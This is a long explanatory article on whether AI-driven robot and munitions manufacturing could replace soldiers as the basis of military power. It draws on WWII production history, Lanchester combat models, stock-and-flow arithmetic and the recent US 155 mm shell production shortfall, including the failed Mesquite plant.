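# Robot and weapons manufacturing as the basis of military power

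## What would it mean for military power to rest on factories instead of soldiers?

For most of modern history, a state raised as many soldiers as it could and armed them with whatever its industry could make. According to a growing body of writing on AI and war, if machines do most of the fighting and AI can run factories, a state's strength will depend much less on how many soldiers it can raise than on how many robots, drones and munitions it can build and replace. Ukraine already shows the first signs of this change. It built around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025, according to *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* (2026), a guest commentary by Andreas Urbanski for the London defence institute RUSI.

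In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could staff its factories with robots, produce more shells and drones than any rival, and need hardly anyone to make or use the weapons. AGI here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. A small country with such industry could outgun a far larger one without it.

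### Why soldiers used to set the limit

Soldiers and factory workers came from the same population, so a larger army left fewer people to work in factories. The US Army ran into this problem in the Second World War. In the autumn of 1941 its planners projected a force of 213 divisions, but it ended up fighting with about 90. Matloff's *The 90-Division Gamble* recounts that about 25 million Americans were physically fit for service, but in late 1942 officials estimated that the economy could spare at most 10.5 million, or 7.8 percent of the population. Germany had 10.9 percent of its people in uniform and Britain 8.2. The American ceiling was lower because the Allies regarded industry as the country's greatest asset in the war, and a bigger army would have taken workers from it.

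Besides limited manpower, Matloff cites scarce shipping, Soviet success against the German army and a deliberate bet on air power as reasons for stopping at 90 divisions. But throughout, planners had to weigh the need for soldiers against the need for factory workers, and robots might end that trade-off. A machine that fights takes no worker off the production line, and a factory without workers leaves more people free for everything else.

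### Three versions of the claim

In its weak form, the claim that factories decide wars means only that production matters more than it used to, which doesn't depend on AI in the factory. This idea is about a century old. A U.S. Army history of mobilization quotes Benedict Crowell, an assistant secretary of war, who concluded that the First World War had overturned the view that preparedness was mainly a matter of trained men. Figures from the Second World War also support the idea. Harrison (2014), in *The Economics of Coercion and Conflict*, calculates that the Allies had 1.4 times as many combatant-years as the Axis (one combatant-year is one person under arms for a year), but built 2.6 times as many combat aircraft and 4.3 times as many armoured vehicles. The Allies' lead in machines was much larger than their lead in soldiers, though these totals cannot show which lead won the war. More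 recently, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, argue that large numbers of cheap, expendable uncrewed systems could let American forces deter or defeat a major power with a larger army.

The middle version adds that machines will replace most combat troops. States have a motive to try this. Urbanski notes that China's workforce will shrink by at least a quarter by 2050, and that Germany can barely find enough volunteers for the 260,000-soldier force NATO expects of it. An army that made this change could still depend on people to repair, supply and command the machines. Factory output might not be decisive either, since skill, geography or nuclear weapons could still give one state an advantage over another with an equally large robot force.

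In the strong version of this idea, the output of robots and munitions decides the military balance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a comparison of schools of thought on AI strategy, describes the scale that supporters of this view have in mind. They envision an industrial explosion, in which physical output grows very fast once automated factories can build more automated factories. A state might then make thousands of interceptors (missiles or drones that destroy incoming weapons) for each missile an enemy fires. At that ratio, even a nuclear arsenal might no longer be a deterrent.

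*Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026), by the forecasting group RethinkX, treats the civilian robot workforce as a military reserve because a warehouse robot can change jobs with a software update. RethinkX concedes that such robots would first need weapons, hardening and secure control. Sending them to the front would also take them out of warehouses, just as conscription took workers out of factories, so the state would face the same labor shortage unless it could build replacements quickly.

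### The steps the strong version needs

The strong version of this claim requires five things to be true: machines can do the fighting, AI can do the factory work, output can grow quickly, the factories survive, and quantity outweighs the enemy's other advantages. Any one of these could be false even if the other four are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%.

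Even enthusiasts expect less of robots in combat than the phrase "factories instead of soldiers" suggests. Urbanski, for example, expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and haul supplies, and expects those that fight to be four-legged machines, aircraft and boats.

Factory work is a separate skill. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since the hardware has been good enough for decades and only the control was missing. Urbanski, citing a Stanford count, reports that AI robots still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks. Robots' lack of skill may matter less than it seems for final assembly, though, because that work might need relatively few people. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that plants making 10 million humanoids (robots of roughly human form) a year would need 40,000 to 120,000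 operating staff. That is fewer than half the soldiers Germany is trying to find, although it excludes the workers who make the parts.

Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical growth will lag well behind growth in AI, because developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, while millions of robots take years to build. Similarly, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that even if a superintelligent AI designed a full missile defence, how quickly a country could build it might still depend on its existing industry.

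A country that relies on factories for military power also has to protect them and keep them supplied. In 1941 the Soviet Union moved much of its arms industry out of the path of the German advance. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) credits this evacuation with saving the specialised defence plants. Weapons output multiplied, but by the end of that year the rest of the economy was in such disorder that steel, coal, electricity, transport and housing for workers had become as urgent as weapons.

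The case for quantity has a mathematical core, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Let R and G be the sizes of a red and a green force, and let r and g be the number of enemy units that one red or one green unit destroys in a given time. Then

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the fight, where R and G are the numbers of red and green units and r and g are the effectiveness of each unit. Red wins if this quantity is positive at the start. Because numbers are squared and effectiveness is not, a force twice as large beats one whose units are three times as effective (2² = 4, which is more than 3). *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) states the same result as a threshold, with red winning if it starts with more than G√(g/r) units.

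In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND Corporation report, Burdette and colleagues (2026) use this rule to argue that AI favours mass. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* retells their example, in which 300 autonomous fighters, each able to destroy nine opponents for every loss, face 950 simpler drones. The square root of nine is three, so the drones win if they outnumber the fighters by more than three to one, which takes more than 900 drones. About 300 of the 950 would survive. Burdette and colleagues also estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so three robotic fighters would cost about a third less than one J-20.

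All this assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy. If the battle breaks up into single duels, a side needs nine times the numbers to offset a ninefold advantage, and the 950 drones would bring down only about 106 of the 300 fighters before the last drone fell. Large numbers of drones also have to be coordinated. *Factories can now build drones faster than armies can learn to use them*, an opinion piece in the Jerusalem Post, argues that drone production has outrun training, and that the advantage will go to forces able to command thousands of machines as one system.

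### Stocks, flows and delays

An army starts a war with a stockpile of weapons already built and stored. Fighting then causes attrition, the steady loss of forces, which production must replace. The stockpile is a stock, a quantity measured at a given moment, while attrition and production are flows, measured per unit of time, such as the number of drones lost or built each month.

Surge capacity is the extra output that industry can reach within a stated time after an emergency begins. The time matters because the lead time, which is the wait between ordering a weapon, component or factory and receiving it, can be longer than the war. *Restoring the Primacy of Army Mobilization Planning* quotes the historian Arthur Herman as saying that the US War Department ordered 10,000 75 mm field guns in the First World War and only 143 reached the front. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot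 plant would take six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries.

Production is limited by its bottleneck, the input in shortest supply. For humanoids, that is currently the reducer, a precision gearbox in a robot joint that lowers a motor's speed to increase its turning force. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough of the scarcest types of reducer for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other industry uses any. Output of four-legged robots has lately doubled about every ten months. At that pace, it would be eight times as large after two and a half years.

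### How large a force can production sustain?

Suppose a state builds P machines a month and loses a fraction L of its force each month. A small force loses few machines, so it grows. As it grows its losses grow too, until they equal production. At that point L times the force equals P, and so the force settles at

P / L.

A state that builds 1,000 machines a month and loses 10 percent of its force each month will end up with 10,000 machines, whether it began the war with none or with 50,000. That final size is monthly production divided by the monthly loss rate, which is the same as production multiplied by the average life of a machine in months. Making machines last twice as long therefore does as much for the force as doubling output. Ukraine's 4 million systems a year come to roughly 330,000 a month. If it lost or used up half its stock every month, it would hold about 670,000 at any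 one time.

Two hypothetical armies each lose 10 percent of their machines a month. Army A starts with 10,000 machines and builds 500 a month, while Army B starts with 2,000 and builds 1,500 a month.

| Month | Army A | Army B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 8,645 | 5,523 |
| 6 | 7,657 | 8,091 |
| 12 | 6,412 | 11,328 |
| 24 | 5,399 | 13,963 |
| Settles at | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Army B overtakes Army A during the sixth month. When loss rates are equal, the larger producer always overtakes eventually. The longest this can take is the gap in starting forces divided by the gap in monthly output, here 8,000 / 1,000, or eight months. With heavier fighting it happens sooner, in the fifth month if both armies lose 20 percent a month. Unequal loss rates can cancel the advantage in production. If Army B lost 30 percent of its machines a month while Army A still lost 10 percent, both would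 approach 5,000 machines and B would never catch up, despite building three times as much.

The weak point of the formula P/L is its fixed loss fraction. The Mathematical Association of America presents a fuller version of Lanchester's model, in which a force receives reinforcements, suffers non-combat losses in proportion to its own size, and suffers combat losses in proportion to the enemy's size. P/L keeps only the reinforcements and the losses that depend on a force's own size. That is reasonable for one-way drones, which an army uses up by flying them, but less so for tanks or aircraft, because a larger enemy destroys more of them. *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) tested equations in which losses depend on the enemy's size on the battle of Iwo Jima, with a term for American troops as they landed, and found that they held.

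A head start is worth far more when losses depend on the enemy's numbers. If each machine in the same two armies destroys a tenth of an enemy machine per month, Army B still overtakes Army A, but after about 16 months instead of six. If each machine destroys more than an eighth of an enemy machine per month (the gap in output divided by the gap in starting forces), Army A's lead widens from the first day. At 0.15, Army A wipes out Army B in under eleven months, even though B's factories produce three times as much as A's.

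In Harrison's account, Germany's lightning campaigns aimed to win before its enemies could mobilise their resources, but this gamble failed in 1941–42, when the Soviet Union survived the initial attack. After Stalingrad, the outcome depended mainly on the Allies' larger resources.

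## How fast did arms production grow in the Second World War?

During the Second World War, the Soviet Union, Germany and the United States all multiplied their output of tanks and aircraft within a few years. These are among the best-documented cases of rapid growth in arms production.

The Soviet and German tank and aircraft figures below come from Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*. The ammunition figures are sums of monthly averages from Harrison (1994), in *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*. Tanks include self-propelled guns, and the American figures for 1941 cover only December.

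| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tanks | 2,800 | 6,600 | 24,700 | 24,000 | 29,000 |
| German tanks | 2,200 | 3,800 | 6,200 | 10,700 | 18,300 |
| American tanks | – | 900 (Dec.) | 27,000 | 38,500 | 20,500 |
| Soviet combat aircraft | 8,300 | 12,400 | 21,700 | 29,900 | 33,200 |
| German combat aircraft | 6,600 | 8,400 | 11,600 | 19,300 | 34,100 |
| American combat aircraft | – | 1,400 (Dec.) | 24,900 | 54,100 | 74,100 |
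| Soviet shells, bombs and mortar rounds (millions) | 43 | 83 | 130 | 175 | 184 |

Soviet tank output almost quadrupled between 1941 and 1942. German tank output took until 1944 to grow by as much. American tank output fell in 1944 because the Army had cut its orders.

War production tends to follow an S-shaped curve, growing by a steady percentage at first and then levelling off near a ceiling. Harrison fitted such a curve to five wartime series, using the formula

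y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt)),

where y is output as a share of its peak, t is time in years, k is the ceiling, a sets the timing and b, a negative number, sets the steepness. Far below the ceiling, output grows at a rate of −b per year, so its doubling time is 0.69 / (−b) years. The fitted values imply early doubling times of about 4.6 months for the United States, 5.3 for Britain in the First World War, 6.3 for the Soviet Union and 8.3 for Britain in the Second. Germany's output rose so gradually that no plausible curve of this shape fits it. Denain and Rivière use growth in wartime cases as a guide to how fast robot output could rise.

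Growth this fast did not last long. Soviet arms output came within 5 percent of its peak in the last quarter of 1942, a year and a half before Germany's levelled off. The growth also did not depend on a growing economy. Harrison (2008), in *Industry and the Economy*, puts Soviet GDP at $359 billion in 1941 and $305 billion in 1943, at 1990 prices, yet tank output more than tripled between those years. American GDP rose by 28 percent over the same period, far less than American arms output. Both countries increased arms output mostly by converting their existing economies to war production, which is a one-time source of growth.

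### The Soviet Union moves its factories

Soviet planners expected to fight at the frontier, so nobody had prepared to evacuate industry when Germany invaded in June 1941. On the second day of the war Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals, and on the third day he set up a committee to organise a general evacuation. By the end of the year the committee had sent more than 1,500 enterprises east, and a smaller wave followed in 1942. Harrison estimates that the two waves together may have involved an eighth of all Soviet industrial assets.

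Some plants restarted very quickly. The Kharkov tractor factory moved out in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. In Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, managers put camp beds beside a heavy press that stamped turret parts, and workers had it running within a fortnight, a job that took four to six months in peacetime. Other factories still stood idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

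The move severely disrupted arms production in the short term. Monthly aircraft output fell from 2,200 in the third quarter of 1941 to 1,059 in the fourth, according to Harrison, and by early 1942 ammunition output had dropped by more than a third. Total tank output kept rising through the autumn only because factories built more light tanks. By the third quarter of 1942, however, they were building about 1,550 heavy and medium tanks a month, over three times as many as a year earlier.

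Much of this recovery depended on changes made before the war. In the mid-1930s the Soviet government forced arms plants to adopt mass production with interchangeable parts, despite resistance from engineers who liked to keep improving designs on the shop floor. Soviet factories built nearly 30,000 tanks between 1930 and 1940, but the army lost a large share of them in the first months of fighting or found them unusable. Harrison argues that building them was still useful because it taught factories and work teams how to make tanks in large numbers.

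The Soviet army also accepted fewer types of weapon. At the start of 1944 Germany had 18 types of tank and armoured vehicle and 42 types of aircraft in production, while the Soviet Union had six and 18. One Soviet factory alone built 15,099 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft, more than a tenth of all the aircraft the country made during the war. Harrison's explanation for the smaller Soviet range is that Soviet commanders were willing to give up variety and the latest improvements to get large numbers of robust, cheap weapons, and German commanders were not.

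Long runs of a few designs saved labour. A T-34 medium tank took 8,000 hours of labour to build in 1941 and 3,700 in 1943, according to figures published after the war by Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Soviet economic planning. Harrison considers Voznesensky's figures representative, since formerly secret archives support them, and calculates that by 1943 the average weapon cost three-fifths of what it had in 1940. These savings help explain how arms output quadrupled while the number of workers in specialised arms production rose only from 1.6 million in 1940 to 2.8 million in 1944.

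The Soviet Union drew the rest of its war resources from the civilian economy. By 1942 total consumption was half its 1940 level and net investment was zero. The army had taken so many men and horses that on one collective farm near Moscow women harnessed themselves to the plough, eight or ten at a time. Harrison estimates that at least 2,000 civilians died prematurely on an average day that year, and doubts that the war effort could have continued under those conditions for more than a few months.

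Victory at Stalingrad and foreign aid both relieved the pressure on the Soviet economy. Most of the aid came from the American Lend-Lease programme, which gave supplies to allies without charge. Aid made up about 5 percent of the resources available to the Soviet economy in 1942 and 10 percent in each of the next two years. Soviet factories made most of the Red Army's weapons throughout, but the army came to depend on imported vehicles, radios, fuel and food. Tank output had already levelled off in 1942, before most of the aid arrived, so Lend-Lease probably did more to sustain the surge in arms production than to start it.

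### Germany and the "Speer miracle"

Hitler made Albert Speer armaments minister in February 1942. The ministry's index of German arms output rose from 100 at the start of that year to 177 a year later, 225 at the start of 1944 and 300 that summer, then fell to 260 in November. Employment in the arms industry grew by only 30 percent by the summer of 1944, so each worker seemed to be producing more than twice as much.

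The older account credits Speer's reforms. He set out to reduce the number of weapon types and design changes, ended polishing and lacquering that did not make weapons deadlier, and had firms share their methods. His administration also replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed prices. The old contracts rewarded waste because they paid a firm its costs plus a percentage, while fixed prices let the firm keep part of any saving. The economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote in 1946 that Speer's administration was the German war economy's one great success, and Speer's memoirs spread the same view.

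*Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) disputes both the figures for the growth of German arms production and the explanation for it. Speer's officials deliberately chose two months of low output as the base for their index, and they hid the growth of 1938 to 1940 by starting in 1942. They also counted repaired aircraft, as well as weapons made in occupied countries such as Poland, where output nearly quadrupled in just over two years.

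Budraß and colleagues examined the annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the German aircraft industry. Value added per worker at these firms grew by 17.3 percent in both 1938 and 1939, 9.2 percent in 1940 and 6 percent in 1941. Under Speer it grew by less than 4 percent a year. The aviation ministry had adopted fixed prices in 1937 and chosen the Ju 88 bomber in 1938 for long production runs at several firms. The firms also invested heavily, expanding their plant and equipment by 16 percent in 1941 and by about 8 percent a year afterwards.

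In *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, Scherner and Streb (2016) extend this case beyond aircraft. Using revised figures for the whole arms industry, they find no break in 1942 and call the miracle a statistical construct. The historian Adam Tooze, whom Harrison quotes, concluded that if there was a true armaments miracle that year, it happened in the Urals.

Germany built about three times as many tanks and aircraft in 1944 as in 1942. The revisionists have the stronger case about what caused this growth. One of Speer's best-known reforms came too late to explain most of it, because Germany was still building 42 types of aircraft in January 1944 and he did not cut the number to five until later that year. The number of aircraft built also overstates the effort behind the last surge in production. Monthly output rose from 1,323 in February 1944 to 3,538 in September,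 but almost 2,900 of September's aircraft were fighters, which took much less metal and labour than bombers.

Some evidence still supports the older account. Output per worker in munitions fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941 and then more than doubled by 1944, so some problem in production must have been fixed. Harrison suggests that the reforms returned production to the rising trend of 1939 and 1940 after a stagnant year. The aircraft audits show no comparable slump, but Budraß and colleagues themselves warned in 2005 that aircraft, which made up about 40 percent of German arms output, might not be typical.

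Both versions depend on forced labour. In 1941 about half a million foreign workers and prisoners of war worked in German war production. By 1944 there were 3.5 million, a third of the munitions workforce. At Heinkel's aircraft plant in Oranienburg, prisoners from the nearby concentration camp made up 53 percent of the manual workers by March 1944. That plant was exceptional, but foreign civilians made up more than a third of Junkers employees in 1943. The Soviet arms industry used prisoners on a smaller scale. Of the 853,000 workers who entered it in 1942, 68,000 were prisoners, although Soviet labour camps supplied many more for mining, logging and construction.

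Forced labour replaced German men whom the army had called up and also let firms expand. Allied bombing kept output below the capacity of the enlarged plants.

### American car makers turn to bombers and tanks

The United States started from almost nothing. *Industrial Mobilization* recounts that soldiers on manoeuvres in 1939 and 1940 used broomsticks as rifles and trucks as tanks. By 1944 more than half of the workers in manufacturing, mining and construction were on military contracts, and the country made roughly 60 percent of all Allied combat munitions. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* reports that the country produced almost 300,000 aircraft and almost 87,000 tanks from 1940 to 1945, and describes a large federal programme to pay for the plants.

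Car makers ran many of these plants. They knew how to organise long assembly lines and thousands of suppliers. In February 1942 the government stopped civilian car production, which freed their workers and managers. Chrysler was already operating a new government-owned tank plant outside Detroit, which built about 22,000 tanks by the end of the war. General Motors converted several East Coast car plants to build fighters and torpedo bombers for the Navy.

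Ford's Willow Run plant, near Ypsilanti in Michigan, was the most ambitious attempt to build aircraft the way carmakers built cars. It made the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited Consolidated in January 1941, thought its methods far too slow, and proposed a factory that would finish a bomber every hour.

Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941. The first bomber built entirely by Ford left the line about 17 months later, in September 1942. The plant, which critics called "Will It Run?", completed only 56 bombers that year.

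Part of the trouble was that Ford stamped aircraft parts with hard steel dies, as it did for cars. This was fast once the dies existed but made every change expensive. The air force kept altering the bomber in response to combat reports, so Ford had to rework tools it had just finished. The plant also needed tens of thousands of workers in a rural area with little housing, and many quit because petrol and tyre rationing made it hard to commute from Detroit.

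Output rose once the air force agreed to keep the design fixed within each batch and make urgent changes at separate modification centres. Ford also moved some of the work to other plants, closer to where people lived. Willow Run's production peaked in 1944 at 428 bombers in a month, close to Sorensen's figure of one per working hour. This was about three years after the plant broke ground and more than two years after the United States entered the war. Ford made about 8,700 B-24s in all, including nearly 1,900 shipped as kits for other companies to assemble.

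### How the learning curve works

Factories usually need less labour for each unit as they make more of them. According to the learning curve, the labour per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number made so far, doubles. If the first unit takes H₁ hours, the nth takes

Hₙ = H₁ × n^(−b).

Here b measures how quickly the factory learns. Each doubling multiplies the hours by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, each doubling cuts them by about 20 percent.

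The T-34 gives a wartime example. Soviet factories had built about 3,100 of these tanks by the end of 1941 and about 31,000 by the end of 1943. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, because 2^3.32 = 10. Over roughly the same period the labour per tank fell from 8,000 hours to 3,700, or to 46 percent of its starting level. The factor for one doubling is therefore

0.46^(1/3.32) ≈ 0.79,

a saving of about 21 percent. This is only approximate, since the hours are averages for each year and engineers were also simplifying the tank.

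The fixed percentage is an approximation. In a 1929 thesis the German officer Wolfram von Richthofen recorded that Junkers needed 21,400 working hours per ton for the first aircraft of a series, 10,300 for the twelfth and 3,600 for the fiftieth. The hours per ton therefore fell by 18 percent with each doubling of output up to the twelfth aircraft, and by 40 percent with each doubling from there to the fiftieth. German air planners nevertheless used his findings to forecast production. They expected the thousandth Ju 88 bomber to take 25,000 hours, but by August 1941 the average at three firms was 15,317, down from 100,000 in October 1939. By 1943 Junkers needed about 7,000.

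Budraß and colleagues conclude that managers did most of the learning, by introducing assembly lines, dividing the work into simpler steps and using more interchangeable parts. At the aircraft maker Siebel, the number of workers needed for final assembly of one Ju 88 fell from 9 to 2.2 in two years. Many workers did not stay long enough to get quicker with practice. At Junkers, people hired within the past year made up about 40 percent of the workforce. Boeing's Seattle plant likewise reached its best performance with workers who had only a year or two of factory experience.

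This matters for automation because knowledge held in tools, layouts and instructions is easier to copy than workers' manual skill. Once one plant found an improvement, all robots running the same software could use it immediately. But plants discover some improvements only after making a great many units.

### What made fast growth possible

**Spare labour.** The United States still had 5 million unemployed people at the end of 1941. Germany had put its unemployed to work before the war and then forced people to work, while the Soviet Union stripped its farms and civilian industry of workers. Automation would change this condition most. Labour was probably the German arms industry's main bottleneck, and firms often could not find enough people to run a second or third shift. Robots could have worked those shifts in the existing plants. But a country would first have to build the robots,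 and in an emergency they would compete with weapons for motors, electronics and factory space.

Wartime arms production relied partly on machine tools bought before the war. The Soviet Union had increased its capital stock in machine-building and metallurgy more than eightfold between 1928 and 1940, and by the late 1930s German aircraft firms had built more capacity than they could use. Ristuccia and Tooze (2013) found in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* that German and American metalworking firms used similar types of machine, though in different proportions. German industry was therefore less backward than its reputation for craft work suggests. Robot workers would need presses, lathes and dies just as human workers did, so automation would ease the limit set by machine tools only if robots could also make those tools quickly.

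Heinkel's Oranienburg plant shows what happened when designs were not frozen. The aviation ministry switched it from complete bombers to Ju 88 wings in 1940, to a new heavy bomber in 1942 and then to fighters. Its output per worker fell while that of other firms rose. Programmable machines should make such changes cheaper, since a plant could retrain all its robots by sending them new instructions. But new software would not have made Ford's steel dies usable for a changed design, and suppliers would still have to change their parts.

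**State control of materials.** From 1943 the US government allocated steel, copper and aluminium to the programmes it considered most urgent. The Soviet government went much further. Between 1940 and 1942 the Soviet arms industry's share of rolled steel rose from 13 to 49 percent, and its share of fuel and power from 19 to 75 percent, according to official reports that Harrison cites. Automation would at first do little to overcome limits on the supply of materials. An automated factory that doubles its output of tanks needs roughly twice as much steel, and until mines and mills expand too, a government that wants the tanks quickly has to divert that steel from other users.

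## Why did shell production fall short after Russia invaded Ukraine?

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 shells a month in 155 mm, the standard caliber for NATO howitzers. Ukrainian gunners were soon firing about 8,000 of these shells a day, according to White (2026), in *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million*. At that rate, a year of American output would have lasted three weeks. The Army aimed to make 100,000 a month by October 2025, but in March 2026 it was making about 36,000.

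The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) found that production fell short because factories could not make enough of the shells' steel bodies. Money was not the obvious constraint, since the Army spent $4.5 billion on producing the shells between February 2022 and September 2025, as Vandiver reported in Stars and Stripes.

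### From steel block to finished round

A shell body starts as a billet, a solid block of steel. At the Scranton Army Ammunition Plant in Pennsylvania, workers heat the billets and send them through three presses. The first pierces the metal, the second squeezes it into a tube, and the third draws the tube out to about 30 inches (Whipple, *Press Process at Scranton Army Ammunition Plant*, 2024).

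Hansen (2020), in *Scranton Army Ammunition Plant Manufactures and Ships Large-Caliber Ammunition Metal Parts*, describes the remaining steps. Inspectors measure each tube at nearly 1,700°F and again after it has cooled for four hours on an underground conveyor. Machines then cut the tube closer to its final shape, a press forms the nose, and a furnace hardens the steel. After a last round of machining, the dimensions must be accurate to within thousandths of an inch. Workers also add a band of soft metal near the base to grip the grooves in the gun barrel. WVIA (2023) reported from Scranton that each shell goes through between 30 and 100 tests, including an ultrasound check for cracks, and that the plant scraps any shell that fails.

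The shell bodies then go to another plant, such as the one in Iowa, where workers melt the explosive, pour it in and let it set. For safety, soldiers fit the fuze, which sets off the explosive, only in the field, Hansen told AFP in a report carried by Kyiv Post. The propellant that drives the shell out of the gun comes in separate charges, which the crew loads behind the shell.

Every shot needs all of these parts, so the scarcest of them is the bottleneck:

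usable rounds = min(bodies, filling capacity, fuzes, propellant charges).

A new filling plant does not increase shell output while shell bodies are in short supply. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but inspectors called body production "the limiting factor", according to Army Times (2026). TNT and other energetics can also run short. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* gives the inspectors' count for each plant that makes shell bodies.

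| Plant | Operator | Planned bodies a month | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | General Dynamics | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | General Dynamics | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | IMT | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | General Dynamics | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

Mesquite accounts for 30,000 of the monthly shortfall of 55,000 shell bodies. Scranton, where the upgrade of old equipment ran into problems, accounts for most of the rest. Even if Mesquite had met its target, the Army would have had only about 76,000 bodies a month.

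If the plants made 46,000 shell bodies in March and the Army got only 36,000 rounds, a step after forging may have held up the other 10,000. Or the lower figure may leave out the Canadian bodies, since the two Pennsylvania plants together made exactly 36,000. A month earlier, Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, had told Congress that the Army could make 56,000 a month, according to Breaking Defense's *Army official ‘not happy’ as Mesquite facility’s 155mm production lags* (2026). He may have meant capacity, which is usually higher than output.

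All of these rates are low compared with the number of shells the United States has to replace. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) reports that gifts to Ukraine, foreign sales and training have taken more than 3.6 million rounds out of American stocks since the war began. Replacing them would take over eight years at 36,000 rounds a month, or three years at 100,000, if no more rounds left the stocks in the meantime.

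### The Mesquite plant

In 2022 General Dynamics was the only company making 155 mm shell bodies in the United States. It could have built more production lines like those in Scranton, which use methods from around the time of the Korean War. That autumn Firat Gezen, the head of its ordnance business, proposed newer methods to the Pentagon. ProPublica reconstructed what followed from internal documents and interviews with 36 current and former employees of the company, the Army, the Pentagon and the White House.

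Gezen's proposal relied on Repkon, a Turkish maker of metal-forming machinery that had never held a Pentagon contract. Repkon's process added flow-forming, a step in which a machine spins the metal at high speed while squeezing it longer and thinner. The same equipment could in principle make shells of several sizes. Repkon also had a production line ready to sell, whereas a traditional line would have to be bought machine by machine.

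But Repkon had designed that line for the M107, an older and simpler shell made from a different steel. The Army wanted the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier and flies farther. Former officials said the equipment had never made an M795. Repkon said other countries were using its machines to make M107s, but it would not let the Americans see those lines, citing its customers' privacy.

The Army went ahead in November 2022 and eventually ordered three lines, although Gezen had proposed one. It did not first require General Dynamics to show that the machines could make an M795 from start to finish. The Army told ProPublica that formal testing had to wait until all the machinery was in place. Officials described the project to inspectors as "high-risk, high-reward", and said they had expected adapting an available line to be faster than buying new M795 equipment.

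The plant opened in May 2024. In the U.S. Army's *Army inaugurates Universal Artillery Projectile Lines facility* (2024), officials advertised it as highly automated and able to switch between parts from 60 mm to 155 mm with little work. Three former workers told ProPublica that the shells displayed at the opening had come from elsewhere.

The flow-forming machines often cracked the steel. Presses misshaped the nose of nearly every shell, and workers had to hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them running. Some robot arms moving steel heated to 1,800°F got soaked in oil and caught fire, while others swung into nearby machines or dropped their loads. Automated carts got lost, conveyors broke down, and the machines' drive cabinets regularly reached 140°F. Repkon's staff withheld some passwords and answered few questions about flow-forming, which probably made it harder for the Americans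 to find the faults.

General Dynamics missed its first milestones within seven months of signing. By August 2025 it had missed eight deadlines, and the Army ordered it to stop work on two of the three lines. As of March 2026 the plant had not made one shell body that met the specification.

Little of this was clear from public statements. In July 2024 the company's chief executive, Phebe Novakovic, told investors that the first line was running and producing as expected, but six former workers say it was making nothing usable at the time. Two months later Doug Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, said any delays amounted to weeks. Measuring American military power by announced factory capacity would have meant counting 30,000 shells a month that were not being made.

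General Dynamics told inspectors that it had "met or exceeded requirements". It told ProPublica that the reporting misrepresented events, but did not identify any errors when asked. Gezen, who retired in January 2025, says that neither the company nor the Army did anything wrong and that Repkon's line was the fastest option.

General Dynamics is now rebuilding the plant without Repkon, using $200 million of its own money, according to Bloomberg's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026). It is replacing most of the Turkish equipment with traditional machines like Scranton's and expects to start production in 2027. The plan is for two lines making 20,000 shell bodies a month. The Army wants other suppliers to make a further 9,000 by December 2028. Inspectors objected that the Army had not explained how a plant with no usable output would reach its new target.

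Estimates of the plant's cost differ because they count different things. Inspectors put the Army's spending to establish the plant at $469 million, while the Army later gave ProPublica a figure of $533 million. The inspectors' total may leave out later payments, such as another $26.3 million that the government paid General Dynamics in December 2025 for the two stopped lines, which could explain part of the gap. Neither figure comes with a breakdown, so the rest of the gap is unexplained. The larger figures, $576 million in the Army's opening announcement and $591 million in Bloomberg's *Army Moves Ahead With Delay-Plagued General Dynamics Ammo Plant* (2026), are the value of the contracts, which is more than the Army has paid so far.

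### European and Russian output

Europe and Russia both appear to have expanded much faster than the United States, although their figures are less reliable.

| | Shells a year near the start of the war | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 168,000 | 432,000 (March 2026 rate) | 155 mm rounds |
| European Union | 300,000–400,000 | over 2 million (February 2026) | 155 mm shells, possibly capacity |
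| Russia | no comparable figure | 3.4 million (2025) | 122, 152 and 203 mm shells |

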